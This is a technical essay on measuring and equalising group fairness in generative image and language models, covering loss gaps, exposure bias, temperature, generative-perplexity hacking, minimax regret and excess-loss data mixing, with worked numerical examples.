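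The image definition has the advantage of matching the study's formal standard of fairness, while the text definition shows both gaps even when they point in opposite directions. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026), a position paper, argues that fairness findings are rarely comparable across papers. Here, the use of two definitions makes findings hard to compare even within one paper.

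### Missing losses and an unclear baseline

Vérine and colleagues plotted each group's loss before and after balancing for faces, but they report no group losses for text. It is therefore unknown whether men's or women's biographies had the higher loss at the start, which of the two groups min-max training mostly trained on, and whether the loss gap closed. The gap may hardly have changed, since the training used a small adapter and six passes through the data.

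The biographies show that the balancing methods narrow quality gaps a little. They can't show whether a smaller loss gap leads to a smaller quality gap, because the study does not report the loss gaps. Reporting each model's average loss on real biographies of men and of women would have let readers test this.

It is also unclear whether the baseline received the same fine-tuning as the other models. Vérine and colleagues label it "pretrained" and describe it as the model that the original developers released, which suggests that it received none. If so, some of the improvement could come from training on Wikipedia biographies, with or without balancing.

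The published samples suggest otherwise. The LLaMA 1B baseline and the reweighted version both wrote about the same invented Polish prime minister, with the same dates of birth and death and much of the same wording. Another pair describes the same invented English actor, with only the month of birth changed. An off-the-shelf chat model and a fine-tuned one would be unlikely to produce such similar text. The baseline may have had ordinary fine-tuning, which would make the comparison fair, or the adapters may have changed very little.

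### Real words in training, generated words in use

Even if the losses for men and women were reported and equal, the quality of the biographies could differ. The loss measures how well the model predicts each word from the real preceding words, but when the model writes a biography, it predicts each word from those it has already written. This training method is called teacher forcing, and the resulting mismatch is called exposure bias. *Controllable AI* (2026) explains that small early errors can compound because they lead to contexts the model never learned to correct.

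In an invented example, a model writing biographies of men and women gives a total probability of 1% at every step to words that make no sense. Real biographies never contain these words, so giving them this probability adds only about 0.01 per word to the loss in both groups. When the model writes a bad word, it recovers immediately in a man's biography but never recovers in a woman's. The two groups' losses could still be exactly equal, but in biographies of 200 words, about 1% of the men's text would be bad, while 87% of the women's biographies would go wrong at some point. On average, 57% of the women's text would come at or after the first bad word.

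Real models do drift in this way, as Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They compared two quantities. One is the usual loss on human text. The other is the model's entropy, which is the same calculation applied to text that the model wrote itself:

$$H=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(\hat{x}_t\mid \hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_{t-1})\right]$$

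The hats mark generated words. The two quantities would be equal for a model that matched human writing perfectly. Cao and colleagues gave models the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and let them continue. The entropy at each step rose as the text got longer, while the loss on real text stayed flat or fell slightly. Rising entropy means the model's predictions of the next token become less certain as it continues its own text, and such text tends to become incoherent.

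The models included Llama 3 at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the same sizes as in the biography study. Larger models drifted almost as fast as smaller ones. On text, the error shrank very slowly with scale. At a typical rate, reducing it tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

Other kinds of model show similar effects. Masked diffusion language models start with a fully hidden text and fill in the words over several steps. *MemDLM* (2026) reports that, by the end of generation, such a model's loss is substantially higher when it has filled in the visible words itself than when they come from real text. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, the difference between errors on real and generated context widens with length.

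Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters for ordinary text. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable effect for audio but cites experiments suggesting that the effect on text may be small. Biographies are also short, so errors have less room to build up. None of these studies compares groups of people, so it is still unclear whether men's and women's biographies drift at different rates. Plotting entropy against length for each group would be an easy way to check.

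### Temperature

When a language model writes, the program usually adjusts the probabilities before it draws the next word. The adjustment has one setting, the temperature *t*:

$$q_t(x)=\frac{q(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_{x'}q(x')^{1/t}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 turns them into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 turns them into about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Training uses a temperature of 1, so changing it later doesn't affect the group losses, but it can change the samples a lot.

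Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, measured how temperature affects precision and recall for code, arithmetic and short stories. Verine and Le Bronnec also worked on the biography study. Lowering the temperature raised precision in every setup but one, and recall fell. Raising the temperature was less useful. In the arithmetic task, recall improved up to a point and then fell to zero. For stories and programming problems, recall barely improved before it fell.

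They explain that only a few words make sense at most points in a text, but the network assigns at least a tiny probability to every word in its vocabulary. They estimated how many words are plausible by counting those that make up 90% of a strong model's probability. These were 0.03% of the vocabulary for programming problems and 3.86% for stories. A higher temperature also moves probability to the implausible words, so the model makes more mistakes and covers less of the real variety.

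In the biography study, women's biographies have higher precision and lower recall than men's, as if the model had written them at a lower temperature. This may be because the model spreads its probability over fewer kinds of life for women than for men. If so, a single temperature for everyone would be too high for men, too low for women, or both.

Vérine and colleagues do not give the temperature they used for the biographies. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) points out that changing the temperature alone can produce different combinations of quality and diversity from one model, so comparing models at a single setting can mislead. Measuring both groups at a range of temperatures would show whether min-max training improves the whole trade-off between quality and diversity or just moves each group along it.

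Temperature also affects how often each group appears. If the model gives "he" a probability of 75% and "she" 25%, a temperature of 0.5 changes the shares to 90% and 10%. Vérine and colleagues found that the baseline models wrote too few biographies of women, in one case only about 16% of the biographies. A low temperature could partly explain this, although the models may also have favoured men at a temperature of 1.

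Instruction tuning has an effect similar to lowering the temperature. Cao and colleagues found that it reduces entropy and raises the loss on human text, which they treat as a loss of diversity. The two Gemma baselines do not fit this pattern, since the instruction-tuned version has lower precision for both groups and higher recall for women (90.28 against 84.90). If both baselines had extra training on biographies, that may have reduced the usual difference.

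### Different losses, different trade-offs

Precision and recall also depend on the training loss. The ordinary loss penalises a model heavily for giving a very low probability to a word in the training text. A variant called GOLD multiplies each word's loss by the square root of the probability the model gives that word, so unlikely words affect training less. Verine and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Olmo-1B, to write stories with several losses. The ordinary loss gave a precision of 81.4 and a recall of 8.9. GOLD gave 99.3 and 0.2, which means almost flawless stories with hardly any variety. A loss they designed to favour recall gave 81.3 and 12.6.

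Two groups can have equal losses by one of these formulas and unequal losses by another. Suppose a model gives every word in men's biographies a probability of 1/4. In women's biographies, it gives half the words a probability of 1 and the other half 1/16. The ordinary loss is 1.39 for both groups, but the GOLD loss is 0.69 for men and 0.35 for women. An engineer who balances the ordinary loss would find no gap to correct, while min-max training with GOLD would concentrate on men's biographies.

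The example also shows that an average loss reveals little about the text behind it. The model gives a moderate probability to every word about men, but for women it predicts half the words with certainty and gives the other half very low probabilities. Samples for the two groups could easily contain different kinds of errors.

### Generative perplexity

Some of the metrics for generated text could make a quality gap disappear without any improvement in the text. A common one is generative perplexity. Ordinary perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on real text. For generative perplexity, a second model *R* scores text that the first model *G* has written, and a lower score is supposed to be better. For texts of *L* tokens, the score splits into two parts:

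$$\log \text{GenPPL}=\frac{1}{L}\left[H(G)+D_{KL}(G\,\|\,R)\right]$$

The first part is the entropy of *G*'s whole texts, which falls when *G* produces less variety. The second part is a divergence between the two models' distributions, which falls when *G* becomes more like *R*. A model can therefore improve its score by repeating itself. A generator gets the best possible score if it always produces the single text with the highest probability under *R*.

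Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, built untrained generators to see how well they could score on generative perplexity, where lower is better. One of them lists the 400 most common tokens in order, starting with a comma, "the" and a full stop, and then repeats the list. Its output is the same every time and makes no sense, but it scored 19.6, against 35.3 for a trained language model. On MAUVE, which compares whole collections of texts and has a maximum of 1, it scored 0.004 and the trained model scored 0.925.

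Researchers often add a second score, the variety of words within each text, to catch repetition. The list of common tokens also passes this check, scoring 5.93 against the trained model's 5.58. The problem affects any pair of scores that grade texts one at a time and average the results. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that a generator with only two different outputs can reach any of the best combinations of two such scores. *Open CDLM* (2026) shows that, for any collection of texts of equal length, some generator that uses at most three of them exactly matches the collection's generative perplexity and word variety.

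A model could therefore write thousands of different biographies of men and only three of women, and both groups could have the same scores. Asking people or other language models to grade the biographies one by one would not reveal the problem either.

Precision and recall compare whole collections, so recall for women would be very low in this case. But they still depend on the embedding model. Franca and Tong found that changing the embedding model affected their rankings more than changing the metric did, moving one generator from second place to ninth. Vérine and colleagues used a single embedding model for the biographies. Scoring the same texts with a second one would show how much of a 20-point gap between men and women comes from the embeddings rather than the biographies.

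## Groups that cannot reach the same minimum loss

A model that reproduces two groups perfectly will usually have a higher loss for one of them, because some data are harder to predict than others. Any change that makes the losses equal makes such a model worse.

### The ideal denoiser

Suppose a denoising network receives a noisy image *x*, the noise level σ and the group label *a*. If the loss is squared error, the best estimate is the average of all the clean images *y* that could have produced *x*, weighted by how likely each one is. This average, *m*ₐ(*x*), is the output of the ideal denoiser for group *a*.

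The error of any other denoiser *D* is the sum of two differences, *y* − *m*ₐ(*x*) and *m*ₐ(*x*) − *D*(*x*). Squaring the sum gives two squares and a product. For any given noisy image, *y* − *m*ₐ(*x*) averages to zero, so the product does too. This leaves

$$L_a(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_a\lVert y-m_a(x)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_a\lVert D(x)-m_a(x)\rVert^2$$

The average of ‖*y* − *m*ₐ(*x*)‖² is the posterior variance, which measures how much the possible clean images still differ once the noisy one is known. It does not depend on the network, so it is the lowest attainable loss at that noise level. The rest of the loss is the excess loss, the average squared distance between the network's output and that of the group's ideal denoiser.

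If a network doesn't receive the group label, its best estimate is an average of the groups' ideal denoisers, weighted by how likely the noisy image is to come from each group. Suppose group A makes up 75% of the data, and every image in A is black (0) while every image in group B is white (1). At very high noise the network can't distinguish the groups, so its best estimate is 0.25. The squared error is then 0.06 for A and 0.56 for B, nine times as high, even though the network fits the pooled data as well as possible. With the label, both errors would be zero.

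### Estimating the lowest attainable loss

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, worked out how to estimate the lowest attainable loss of a whole dataset without training a network. They rewrite the posterior variance as

$$L^*(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}\lVert y\rVert^2-\mathbb{E}\lVert m(x)\rVert^2$$

The average of ‖*y*‖² takes one pass through the data. The ideal denoiser *m*(*x*) is a weighted average of all the training images, in which images closer to *x* count for more:

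$$m(x)=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,e^{-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Take a dataset with two one-pixel images, 0 and 1, and a noisy value of 0.2. If σ is 0.5, the weights are 0.77 and 0.23, so the ideal estimate is 0.23 and the posterior variance is 0.18. If σ is 0.1, almost all the weight goes to the image 0, and the variance is close to zero. If σ is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the variance is about 0.25, the variance of the dataset.

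The full calculation compares every noisy image with every training image. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, and the estimate can use two or three times as many noisy images, so a single noise level can require billions of comparisons. For larger datasets, Xu and colleagues use random subsets of the training images. At low noise, nearly all the weight belongs to the source image, the clean image from which the noisy one was made, and a random subset will usually miss it. They therefore make the noisy images from images in the subset. But the subset then always contains the source image, which makes denoising look too easy and the estimate too low. To correct this, they divide the source image's weight by a constant. The corrected estimates stay very close to the full calculation on CIFAR-10 and on FFHQ at 64 by 64 pixels.

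In every dataset tested, the lowest attainable loss rises with the noise level. It stays near zero up to a critical point, where noisy versions of different images begin to overlap, then climbs quickly and levels off at the variance of the data. ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, levels off at a higher loss than CIFAR-10 or FFHQ. A group of people whose photographs are more varied would also have a higher minimum loss at high noise.

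Xu and colleagues did not compare groups of people, but their method would work on FFHQ's photographs of men and photographs of women separately. This would show whether any network could remove the 3 to 5% loss differences in the face generators.

Such a comparison would need equal numbers of photographs from each group. When there are fewer images, they tend to be farther apart and their noisy versions overlap less, so a smaller group can appear easier to denoise just because it is smaller. The estimate also describes the training images, not the population they come from. A network whose loss matched the estimate would have overfitted, and Xu and colleagues warn against treating it as a target.

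### Excess loss and image quality

Xu and colleagues used their estimates to find where existing diffusion models could improve. On CIFAR-10, most models had a large excess loss at middle noise levels (σ between about 0.14 and 7.4). They then designed a training schedule that samples noise levels with high weighted excess loss more often. The weight is the inverse of the lowest attainable loss, up to a cap, plus an extra amount for noise levels below the critical point.

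The table shows FID with the usual schedule and with theirs. EDM is the design by Karras and colleagues, flow matching is a related way of turning noise into images, and LightningDiT is a larger image generator. The flow-matching rows all use the EDM sampler.

| Model and data | Usual schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| EDM, CIFAR-10 with class labels | 1.79 | 1.75 |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 without labels | 1.98 | 1.94 |
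| EDM, ImageNet at 64 pixels | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| Flow matching, CIFAR-10 with class labels | 2.07 | 1.77 |
| Flow matching, CIFAR-10 without labels | 2.24 | 2.03 |
| Flow matching, ImageNet at 64 pixels | 3.06 | 2.29 |
| LightningDiT, ImageNet at 256 pixels | 2.29 | 2.08 |

FID improved in every row, though only slightly for EDM on CIFAR-10. For LightningDiT, precision rose from 0.76 to 0.77 and recall stayed at 0.66.

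A lower excess loss doesn't always give better images. When Xu and colleagues compared existing models, those with a higher excess loss around the critical point tended to have better FID. A lower excess loss was associated with better FID only at noise levels below that point. They conclude that a model can benefit from a worse fit around the critical point if it gets a better fit at lower noise. Two groups could therefore have the same total excess loss but different image quality if their errors are at different noise levels.

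### Two groups with different spreads

A one-dimensional example shows how equal losses can affect a group with a lower minimum loss. Both groups' real data are normally distributed with a mean of zero. The standard deviation *s* is 1 in the varied group and 0.5 in the uniform group. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

For normal data, the ideal denoiser multiplies the noisy value by a fixed factor, and the lowest attainable loss has a simple formula:

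$$m(x)=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,x,\qquad L^*=\frac{s^2\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

The ideal factor is 0.8 for the varied group and 0.5 for the uniform group. The lowest attainable losses are 0.200 and 0.125, so a perfect model has a loss gap of 0.075.

No model can bring the varied group below 0.200, so the losses can be equal only if the uniform group's loss rises to at least that level. If the denoiser multiplies the uniform group's noisy values by *c*, the loss is

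$$L=0.125+0.5\,(c-0.5)^2$$

This equals 0.200 when *c* is 0.113 or 0.887. An ideal denoiser would use the first factor for data with a variance of 0.03 and the second for data with a variance of 1.97. The true variance is 0.25.

If the denoiser made the corresponding mistake at every noise level, the generated samples would have a standard deviation of either 0.18 or 1.40, whereas the real data's is 0.5. At 0.18, the samples would bunch around the mean and have too little diversity. At 1.40, fidelity would be poor, because about 48% of the samples would lie more than two real standard deviations from the mean, compared with 5% of the real data. The loss is 0.200 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which problem the model has.

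The calculation covers only one noise level. A sampler uses the network at many levels, and a mistake at one of them may have little effect on the finished samples if the network is accurate at the others.

Min-max training can end up at the factor of 0.113 by itself. Suppose the denoiser has a separate factor for each group and both start at zero, which gives a loss of 1.00 for the varied group and 0.25 for the uniform group. The program trains only on the varied group until its loss reaches 0.25, then alternates between the two as their losses fall together. The varied group's loss can't go below 0.200, so training on the uniform group stops once its loss reaches that level. The uniform group's factor has then risen from 0 to 0.113. In a real network the groups share most parameters, so training on one group will often help the other.

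### Group shares in the likelihood loss

The loss of a language model has a similar minimum, plus a part that depends on how often the model generates each group. Assume that every text belongs to exactly one group, so a biography is about either a man or a woman. The probability of a text is then the model's share for its group, *q*(*a*), times the text's probability within that group. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the group's real texts gives

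$$L_a=H(P_a)+D_{KL}(P_a\,\|\,Q_a)-\log q(a)$$

This is the loss for a whole text, not the average per token. *H*(*P*ₐ) is the entropy of the group's real texts, which is high when they are varied and hard to predict. The KL divergence is the extra loss from a mismatch between real and generated texts of that group, and is zero for a perfect model. The term −log *q*(*a*) is the extra loss from not knowing the group in advance, and putting the group in the prompt removes it.

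Suppose women make up 25% of the biographies and men 75%, and the two groups' texts have equal entropy. A perfect model generates the groups in those shares, so the last term is 1.39 for women and 0.29 for men. The loss gap is log 3, or about 1.10 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Over 200 tokens, that is only 0.0055 nats per token.

If the entropies are equal, one way to close this gap is to generate as many biographies of women as of men, which makes the last term 0.69 for both groups. This changes how often each group appears but does not improve the biographies. The other way is to keep the shares the same and make the men's biographies worse until their loss has risen by 1.10.

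Small differences in entropy can cause much larger differences in the groups' shares of the model's output. If a model is perfect within each group, min-max training minimizes the largest group loss by making each group's share proportional to *e* to the power of its entropy. Suppose an average biography has an entropy of 400 nats in one group and 404 in the other, a difference of 1%. Min-max training on the raw loss would then make about 98% of the model's biographies about the second group, which is harder to predict.

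### Subtracting a baseline

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem with restaurant reviews and news in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews (lower is better). When 90% of the training sentences came from news, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. To get one model that worked well on every topic, they automatically sorted the sentences into ten topics and trained mainly on the topics with the highest loss.

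With the raw loss, this led the model to focus almost entirely on news, which has higher entropy, and its results on reviews were poor. Oren and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline, the loss of the best possible model for that topic *z*:

$$\ell(x,z)=\log p(x\mid z)-\log q_\theta(x)$$

Averaged over a topic, this baselined loss is the KL divergence between the topic's real text and the model. Training with it gave 5.5 points lower perplexity on reviews than ordinary training on the same mixture, and 4 points lower on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

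Nobody knows the true entropy of a topic, so Oren and colleagues estimated it with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before. This greatly overestimates the entropy, but they point out that the error does no harm if it is about the same for every topic, because adding a constant to all the baselines doesn't change which topic is worst. The error could differ between groups, though, because a bigram model would overestimate more for texts in which later sentences depend heavily on earlier ones.

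The baseline removes the entropy from the group loss but leaves the cost of the group's share. In a small example with 10% reviews and 90% news, the method of Oren and colleagues produces a model that gives both topics equal weight. An engineer who wants to keep the original shares has to subtract −log *p*(*a*) as well, where *p*(*a*) is the group's real share. The excess loss over a perfect model of the actual data is then

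$$L_a-L_a^*=D_{KL}(P_a\,\|\,Q_a)+\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

This is zero for every group when the model is perfect.

### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) generalized the idea in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. They define a model's regret on a group as its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model has on that group, and choose the model whose largest regret across groups is smallest.

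They show how much this can matter with two groups of numbers and only two possible models. In the steady group, every value is 0.1. In the noisy group, half the values are 0 and half are 1. One model always guesses 0.3 and the other always guesses 0.6, and the loss is the squared error:

| Model | Loss, steady / noisy | Regret, steady / noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses 0.3 | 0.04 / 0.29 | 0 / 0.03 |
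| Guesses 0.6 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.21 / 0 |

A rule that minimises the highest loss selects the model that predicts 0.6, because its highest loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the model that predicts 0.3. However, the largest regret is 0.21 for the 0.6 model and only 0.03 for the 0.3 model. The groups' true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is a better compromise.

The example also shows why equal losses can mislead. The model that guesses 0.6 has almost equal losses, 0.25 and 0.26. The best possible guess for each group would have losses of 0 and 0.25, so this model's excess losses are 0.25 and 0.01. The model that guesses 0.3 has a loss gap of 0.25, but its excess loss is 0.04 for both groups.

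Something similar happens with the two normal distributions above if the network is too simple to tell the groups apart and has to use one factor for both. The groups are of equal size, and the varied group comes first:

| Training aim | Factor | Losses | Excess losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest maximum loss | 0.80 | 0.200 / 0.170 | 0 / 0.045 |
| Lowest average loss | 0.71 | 0.209 / 0.148 | 0.009 / 0.023 |
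| Lowest maximum excess loss | 0.68 | 0.217 / 0.142 | 0.017 / 0.017 |

Minimising the maximum loss gives the varied group its ideal denoiser, so all the excess loss falls on the uniform group. Minimising the maximum excess loss instead splits the excess evenly between the groups, and the gap between their losses grows from 0.030 to 0.075.

Regret isn't always the better criterion. Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case with three models and two groups. Model A has a loss of 0.50 on the first group and 0.90 on the second. Model B has a loss slightly above 0.50 on the first and 0.40 on the second. Model C has zero loss on the first group but does very badly on the second. Most people would choose B over A, but minimax regret chooses A. Because C has zero loss on the first group, A and B both have large regret there, and A's slightly lower loss on that group decides the choice. A model that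 does extremely well on one group but very badly on another can therefore distort the comparison between other models.

### Excess loss over a reference model

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used excess loss to decide how much text of each kind should go into the training data of a large language model. Their groups are domains such as Wikipedia, computer code and web pages. The method has three steps:

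1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on the default mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, and keep increasing the weight of domains where its loss is furthest above the reference model's. Record the average weight of each domain.
3. Train the large model in the ordinary way on data sampled in proportion to these weights.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to find the domain weights, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters using those weights. On the Pile, a dataset with 22 domains, the share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and the model matched the accuracy of ordinary training in 2.6 times fewer steps. Weighting domains by the proxy's loss alone, which favours the hardest ones, did not achieve the same gains,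 and neither did favouring the domains that were easiest for the reference model.

DoReMi lowered the loss in all 22 domains, including those that received less data, but hardly made the losses more equal. The worst domain's loss dropped from 1.71 to 1.46 and the average from 1.64 to 1.40, so the gap between them narrowed from 0.07 to 0.06.

The proxy is the model that goes through min-max training, while the large model only trains on a different mixture of data. At 1 billion parameters, the proxy had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size in every domain, averaging 2.02 against 1.87. An ordinary model trained on the new mixture reached 1.83. Xie and colleagues suspect that changing how often the model trains on each domain works better than multiplying that domain's loss. If so, the same may apply to groups of people, since reweighting and min-max training both act on the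 loss.

### Later results on downstream tasks

DoReMi looks less effective in newer comparisons. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile and tested them on 13 tasks. The average score was 45.75 with weights chosen by people and 47.94 with DoReMi's weights. But training on web text alone gave 47.83, so most of DoReMi's advantage may come from using more web text. RegMix, which predicts the effect of a mixture from many small training runs, scored 48.22, and the paper's own method scored 48.50.

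Yuan and colleagues also found that DoReMi's weights swing widely during training and that finding the weights took about 87 times as much computation as their own method. DoReMi did better in a second test restricted to computer code and emails, where it scored 38.18 and RegMix scored 33.15.

Other work has moved away from balancing the losses of training domains. *Olmix* (2026) describes the mixing method behind the Olmo 3 language models, which aims to minimize average loss on a set of downstream tasks. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the mixture with the lowest perplexity on held-out text was not always the best on downstream tasks, and attributes this to differences between the text and the tasks. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also notes that held-out loss and downstream performance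 do not always agree.

These tests mostly measure whether a model answers questions correctly, not the quality and variety of what it generates. A study of robots comes closer, because it judges the actions that a model produces. Sima, Xue and Guo (2026), in *ProMix*, used excess loss to choose a mixture of recordings from seven kinds of task, such as opening doors and inserting pegs. They trained models on the mixture and let them control real robots. They also tried removing the reference model, so that the search minimised the highest raw loss, and removing a term that keeps the weights from concentrating on a few tasks. Success rates, in percent, were:

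| Mixture | Average over tasks | Worst task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68.4 | 51.4 |
| Full method | 76.2 | 68.5 |
| Without the reference model | 72.4 | 54.2 |
| Without the term that spreads the weights | 73.8 | 48.7 |

Removing the reference model lowered the average score by 3.8 points and the worst task's score by 14.3 points, even though that search ran for 50% more steps. Using the raw loss put most of the weight on a single task. Sima and colleagues attribute this to noisy recordings, which have a high loss however well the model has learned. The mixture based on raw loss was still better than equal weights, both on average and on the worst task. With the reference model but without the spreading term, the worst task did worse than with equal weights.

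### Reference models and the true minimum

A reference model's loss is an estimate of the lowest attainable loss, and it is usually too high. Sima and colleagues give an example in which a task has a lowest attainable loss of 0.20, the reference model has a loss of 0.50 and the proxy has a loss of 0.60. The measured excess loss is 0.10, but the true excess is 0.40. Once the proxy reaches 0.50, the measured excess is zero and the task appears to have no room for improvement.

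Measuring excess loss against a reference model is especially problematic for small groups, because a reference model trained on the usual mixture may have learned little about them. Suppose the lowest attainable loss is 2.0 for both a large and a small group, and the reference model's loss is 2.1 on the large group and 2.6 on the small one. If a new model has losses of 2.3 and 2.6, its measured excess is 0.2 for the large group and zero for the small one, but its true excess is 0.3 and 0.6. Training would concentrate on the large group, although the small group is twice as far from its minimum.

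The results also depend on the reference model. Xie and colleagues repeated their method on another dataset, each time training a new reference model with the previous weights. Between the first and second rounds, the weight of conversations rose from 0.10 to 0.22 and the weight of forums fell from 0.16 to 0.04. The first round's weights gave about the same accuracy as equal weights, while the second round's weights matched the accuracy of weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. With larger models on the Pile, most of the extra weight went to a different collection of web pages.

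DoReMi introduces another error by clipping negative excess losses to zero for each token, because its algorithm requires non-negative values. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference model's on half the tokens and 0.5 lower on the other half, the average difference is zero, but the clipped average is 0.25. Domains where the two models' losses often differ can therefore appear to need more training than they do.

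Training a separate model for each group gives a more direct estimate of that group's minimum loss. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, train these models alongside the shared one and use their current losses as baselines. The baselines start too high and improve during training, which biases the choice of the worst group. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks fast enough for the method to work almost as well as if the minimum losses were known. Their proof assumes convex losses, for which every local minimum is a global minimum, but neural network losses are not convex. A group with little data would also get a poor separate model, which would make its baseline unreliable.

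Groups with equal excess losses could still differ in sample quality even if the baselines were exact. In the example with two normal distributions, suppose both groups have an excess loss of 0.075 and the denoiser underestimates the variance of both. The denoiser then corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.56 for the varied group, where the true value is 1, and 0.18 for the uniform group, where the true value is 0.5. The varied group keeps 56% of its spread and the uniform group only 36%.

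## A generator that produces noise for one group at little cost in likelihood

Two groups can have almost equal losses but very different samples, even when their lowest attainable losses are the same. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes an image generator that has a nearly perfect likelihood but produces noise 99% of the time. The idea is credited there to van den Oord and Dambre.

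### Noise in 99% of samples

The likelihood loss of an image is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model gives it. Take a good model *p* and a second generator *q* that produces only white noise. For each new image, the program uses *p* with probability 1% and *q* with probability 99%. The combined density of a real image *x* is at least 0.01*p*(*x*), so

$$-\log\left[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\right]\ \le\ -\log p(x)+\log 100$$

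The extra loss is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, per image, whatever the image's size. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so this comes to 0.0015 nats, or 0.0022 bits, per value. By comparison, Theis and colleagues note that the losses of different models on CIFAR-10, which has images of this size, can differ by thousands of nats per image.

Suppose a generator receives the group label and uses the good model for men and the mixture for women. If the good model has the same loss on both groups, the loss gap is at most 0.0022 bits per value, even though 99% of the pictures of women are noise. A gap that small disappears when a paper rounds to two decimals. Even if only one picture of a woman in 1.8 billion were good, the gap would be at most about 0.01 bits per value, the smallest that two decimals can show.

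A tiny flaw in the men's pictures would make the losses for men and women equal. If real photographs contain independent, normally distributed grain in every value, a model that makes this grain 4% too strong has an extra loss of about 4.6 nats per image. With equal losses, the model would still produce slightly grainy pictures for men and almost nothing but noise for women.

The loss barely changes because it only measures how well the model fits real images. Theis and colleagues point out that the mixture would still be good at filling in missing parts of a photograph, since the visible parts make it almost certain that the image came from *p*. The mixture would also still be good at removing moderate noise. A photograph with moderate noise added looks far more like a photograph than like white noise, so the mixture's ideal denoiser gives almost exactly the same output as the good model's.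 The two denoisers differ mainly at very high noise levels, where sampling starts.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact generator, but likelihood training tends to err in this direction when a model can't fit the data. Theis and colleagues fitted a single normal distribution to data with several clusters. The fit with the best likelihood covered all the clusters but also put a lot of probability on the empty space between them.

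### Good samples with a poor likelihood

Conversely, a lookup table that stores enough training images and returns one at random produces convincing pictures but has a very poor likelihood on new images. To give the table a density, Theis and colleagues add normally distributed noise, too faint to see, to each image it returns.

For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and a new photograph differs from the nearest stored one by 30 grey levels at a typical pixel. This difference alone adds 30²/2 = 450 nats per value to the loss, or about 650 bits, while trained diffusion models have losses of about 3 bits per value. A generator that used the table for women and an ordinary model for men would have a loss hundreds of bits per value higher for women, although its pictures of women would look real.

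Theis and colleagues also mix 1% of a good model with 99% of a lookup table. The mixture's pictures nearly always look real, and its loss is at most 4.61 nats higher than the good model's. An engineer could use the same kind of mixture to raise precision for one group to almost 100% without the model learning anything new about that group.

### What a very small excess loss guarantees

An excess loss close enough to zero does guarantee good samples. For a generator that receives the group label, the excess likelihood loss on a group is the KL divergence between the group's real and generated images. Pinsker's inequality relates this to the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event:

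$$\mathrm{TV}(P_a,Q_a)\ \le\ \sqrt{D_{KL}(P_a\,\|\,Q_a)/2}$$

The guarantee for precision and recall applies to their exact definitions, which the spheres in feature space only approximate. Exact precision is the probability that a generated image lies in the region where real images occur. Real images lie there with probability 1, so generated images lie there with probability at least 1 − TV. Swapping real and generated images gives the same bound for recall. Since TV is at most √(KL/2), both precision and recall are at least 1 − √(KL/2).

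Guaranteeing 0.9 in this way requires a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats per image. For a 32 by 32 colour image, that is 0.0000065 nats per value, about 1/230 of the log-likelihood lost to the noise.

Pinsker's inequality bounds the error in the proportion of images with any yes-or-no property, and for some properties the bound is almost exact. If 50% of the men in real images and 40% of the men in generated images have beards, and nothing else differs, the KL divergence is 0.0204 nats. The divergence therefore can't be allowed to go much above 0.02 nats if all such proportions must be right within ten percentage points.

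For precision alone, a direct calculation gives a better guarantee:

$$\text{precision}\ \ge\ e^{-D_{KL}(P_a\,\|\,Q_a)}$$

An excess loss of 0.105 nats then guarantees a precision of at least 90%. An excess loss of 4.61 nats guarantees only 1%, which is the noise generator's precision, so the noise generator has the lowest precision possible at that excess loss.

Exact recall is 100% whenever the KL divergence is finite, because the model can then produce every kind of real image, even if it hardly ever does. The noise generator therefore has 100% exact recall, but its recall measured on 50,000 samples can be much lower.

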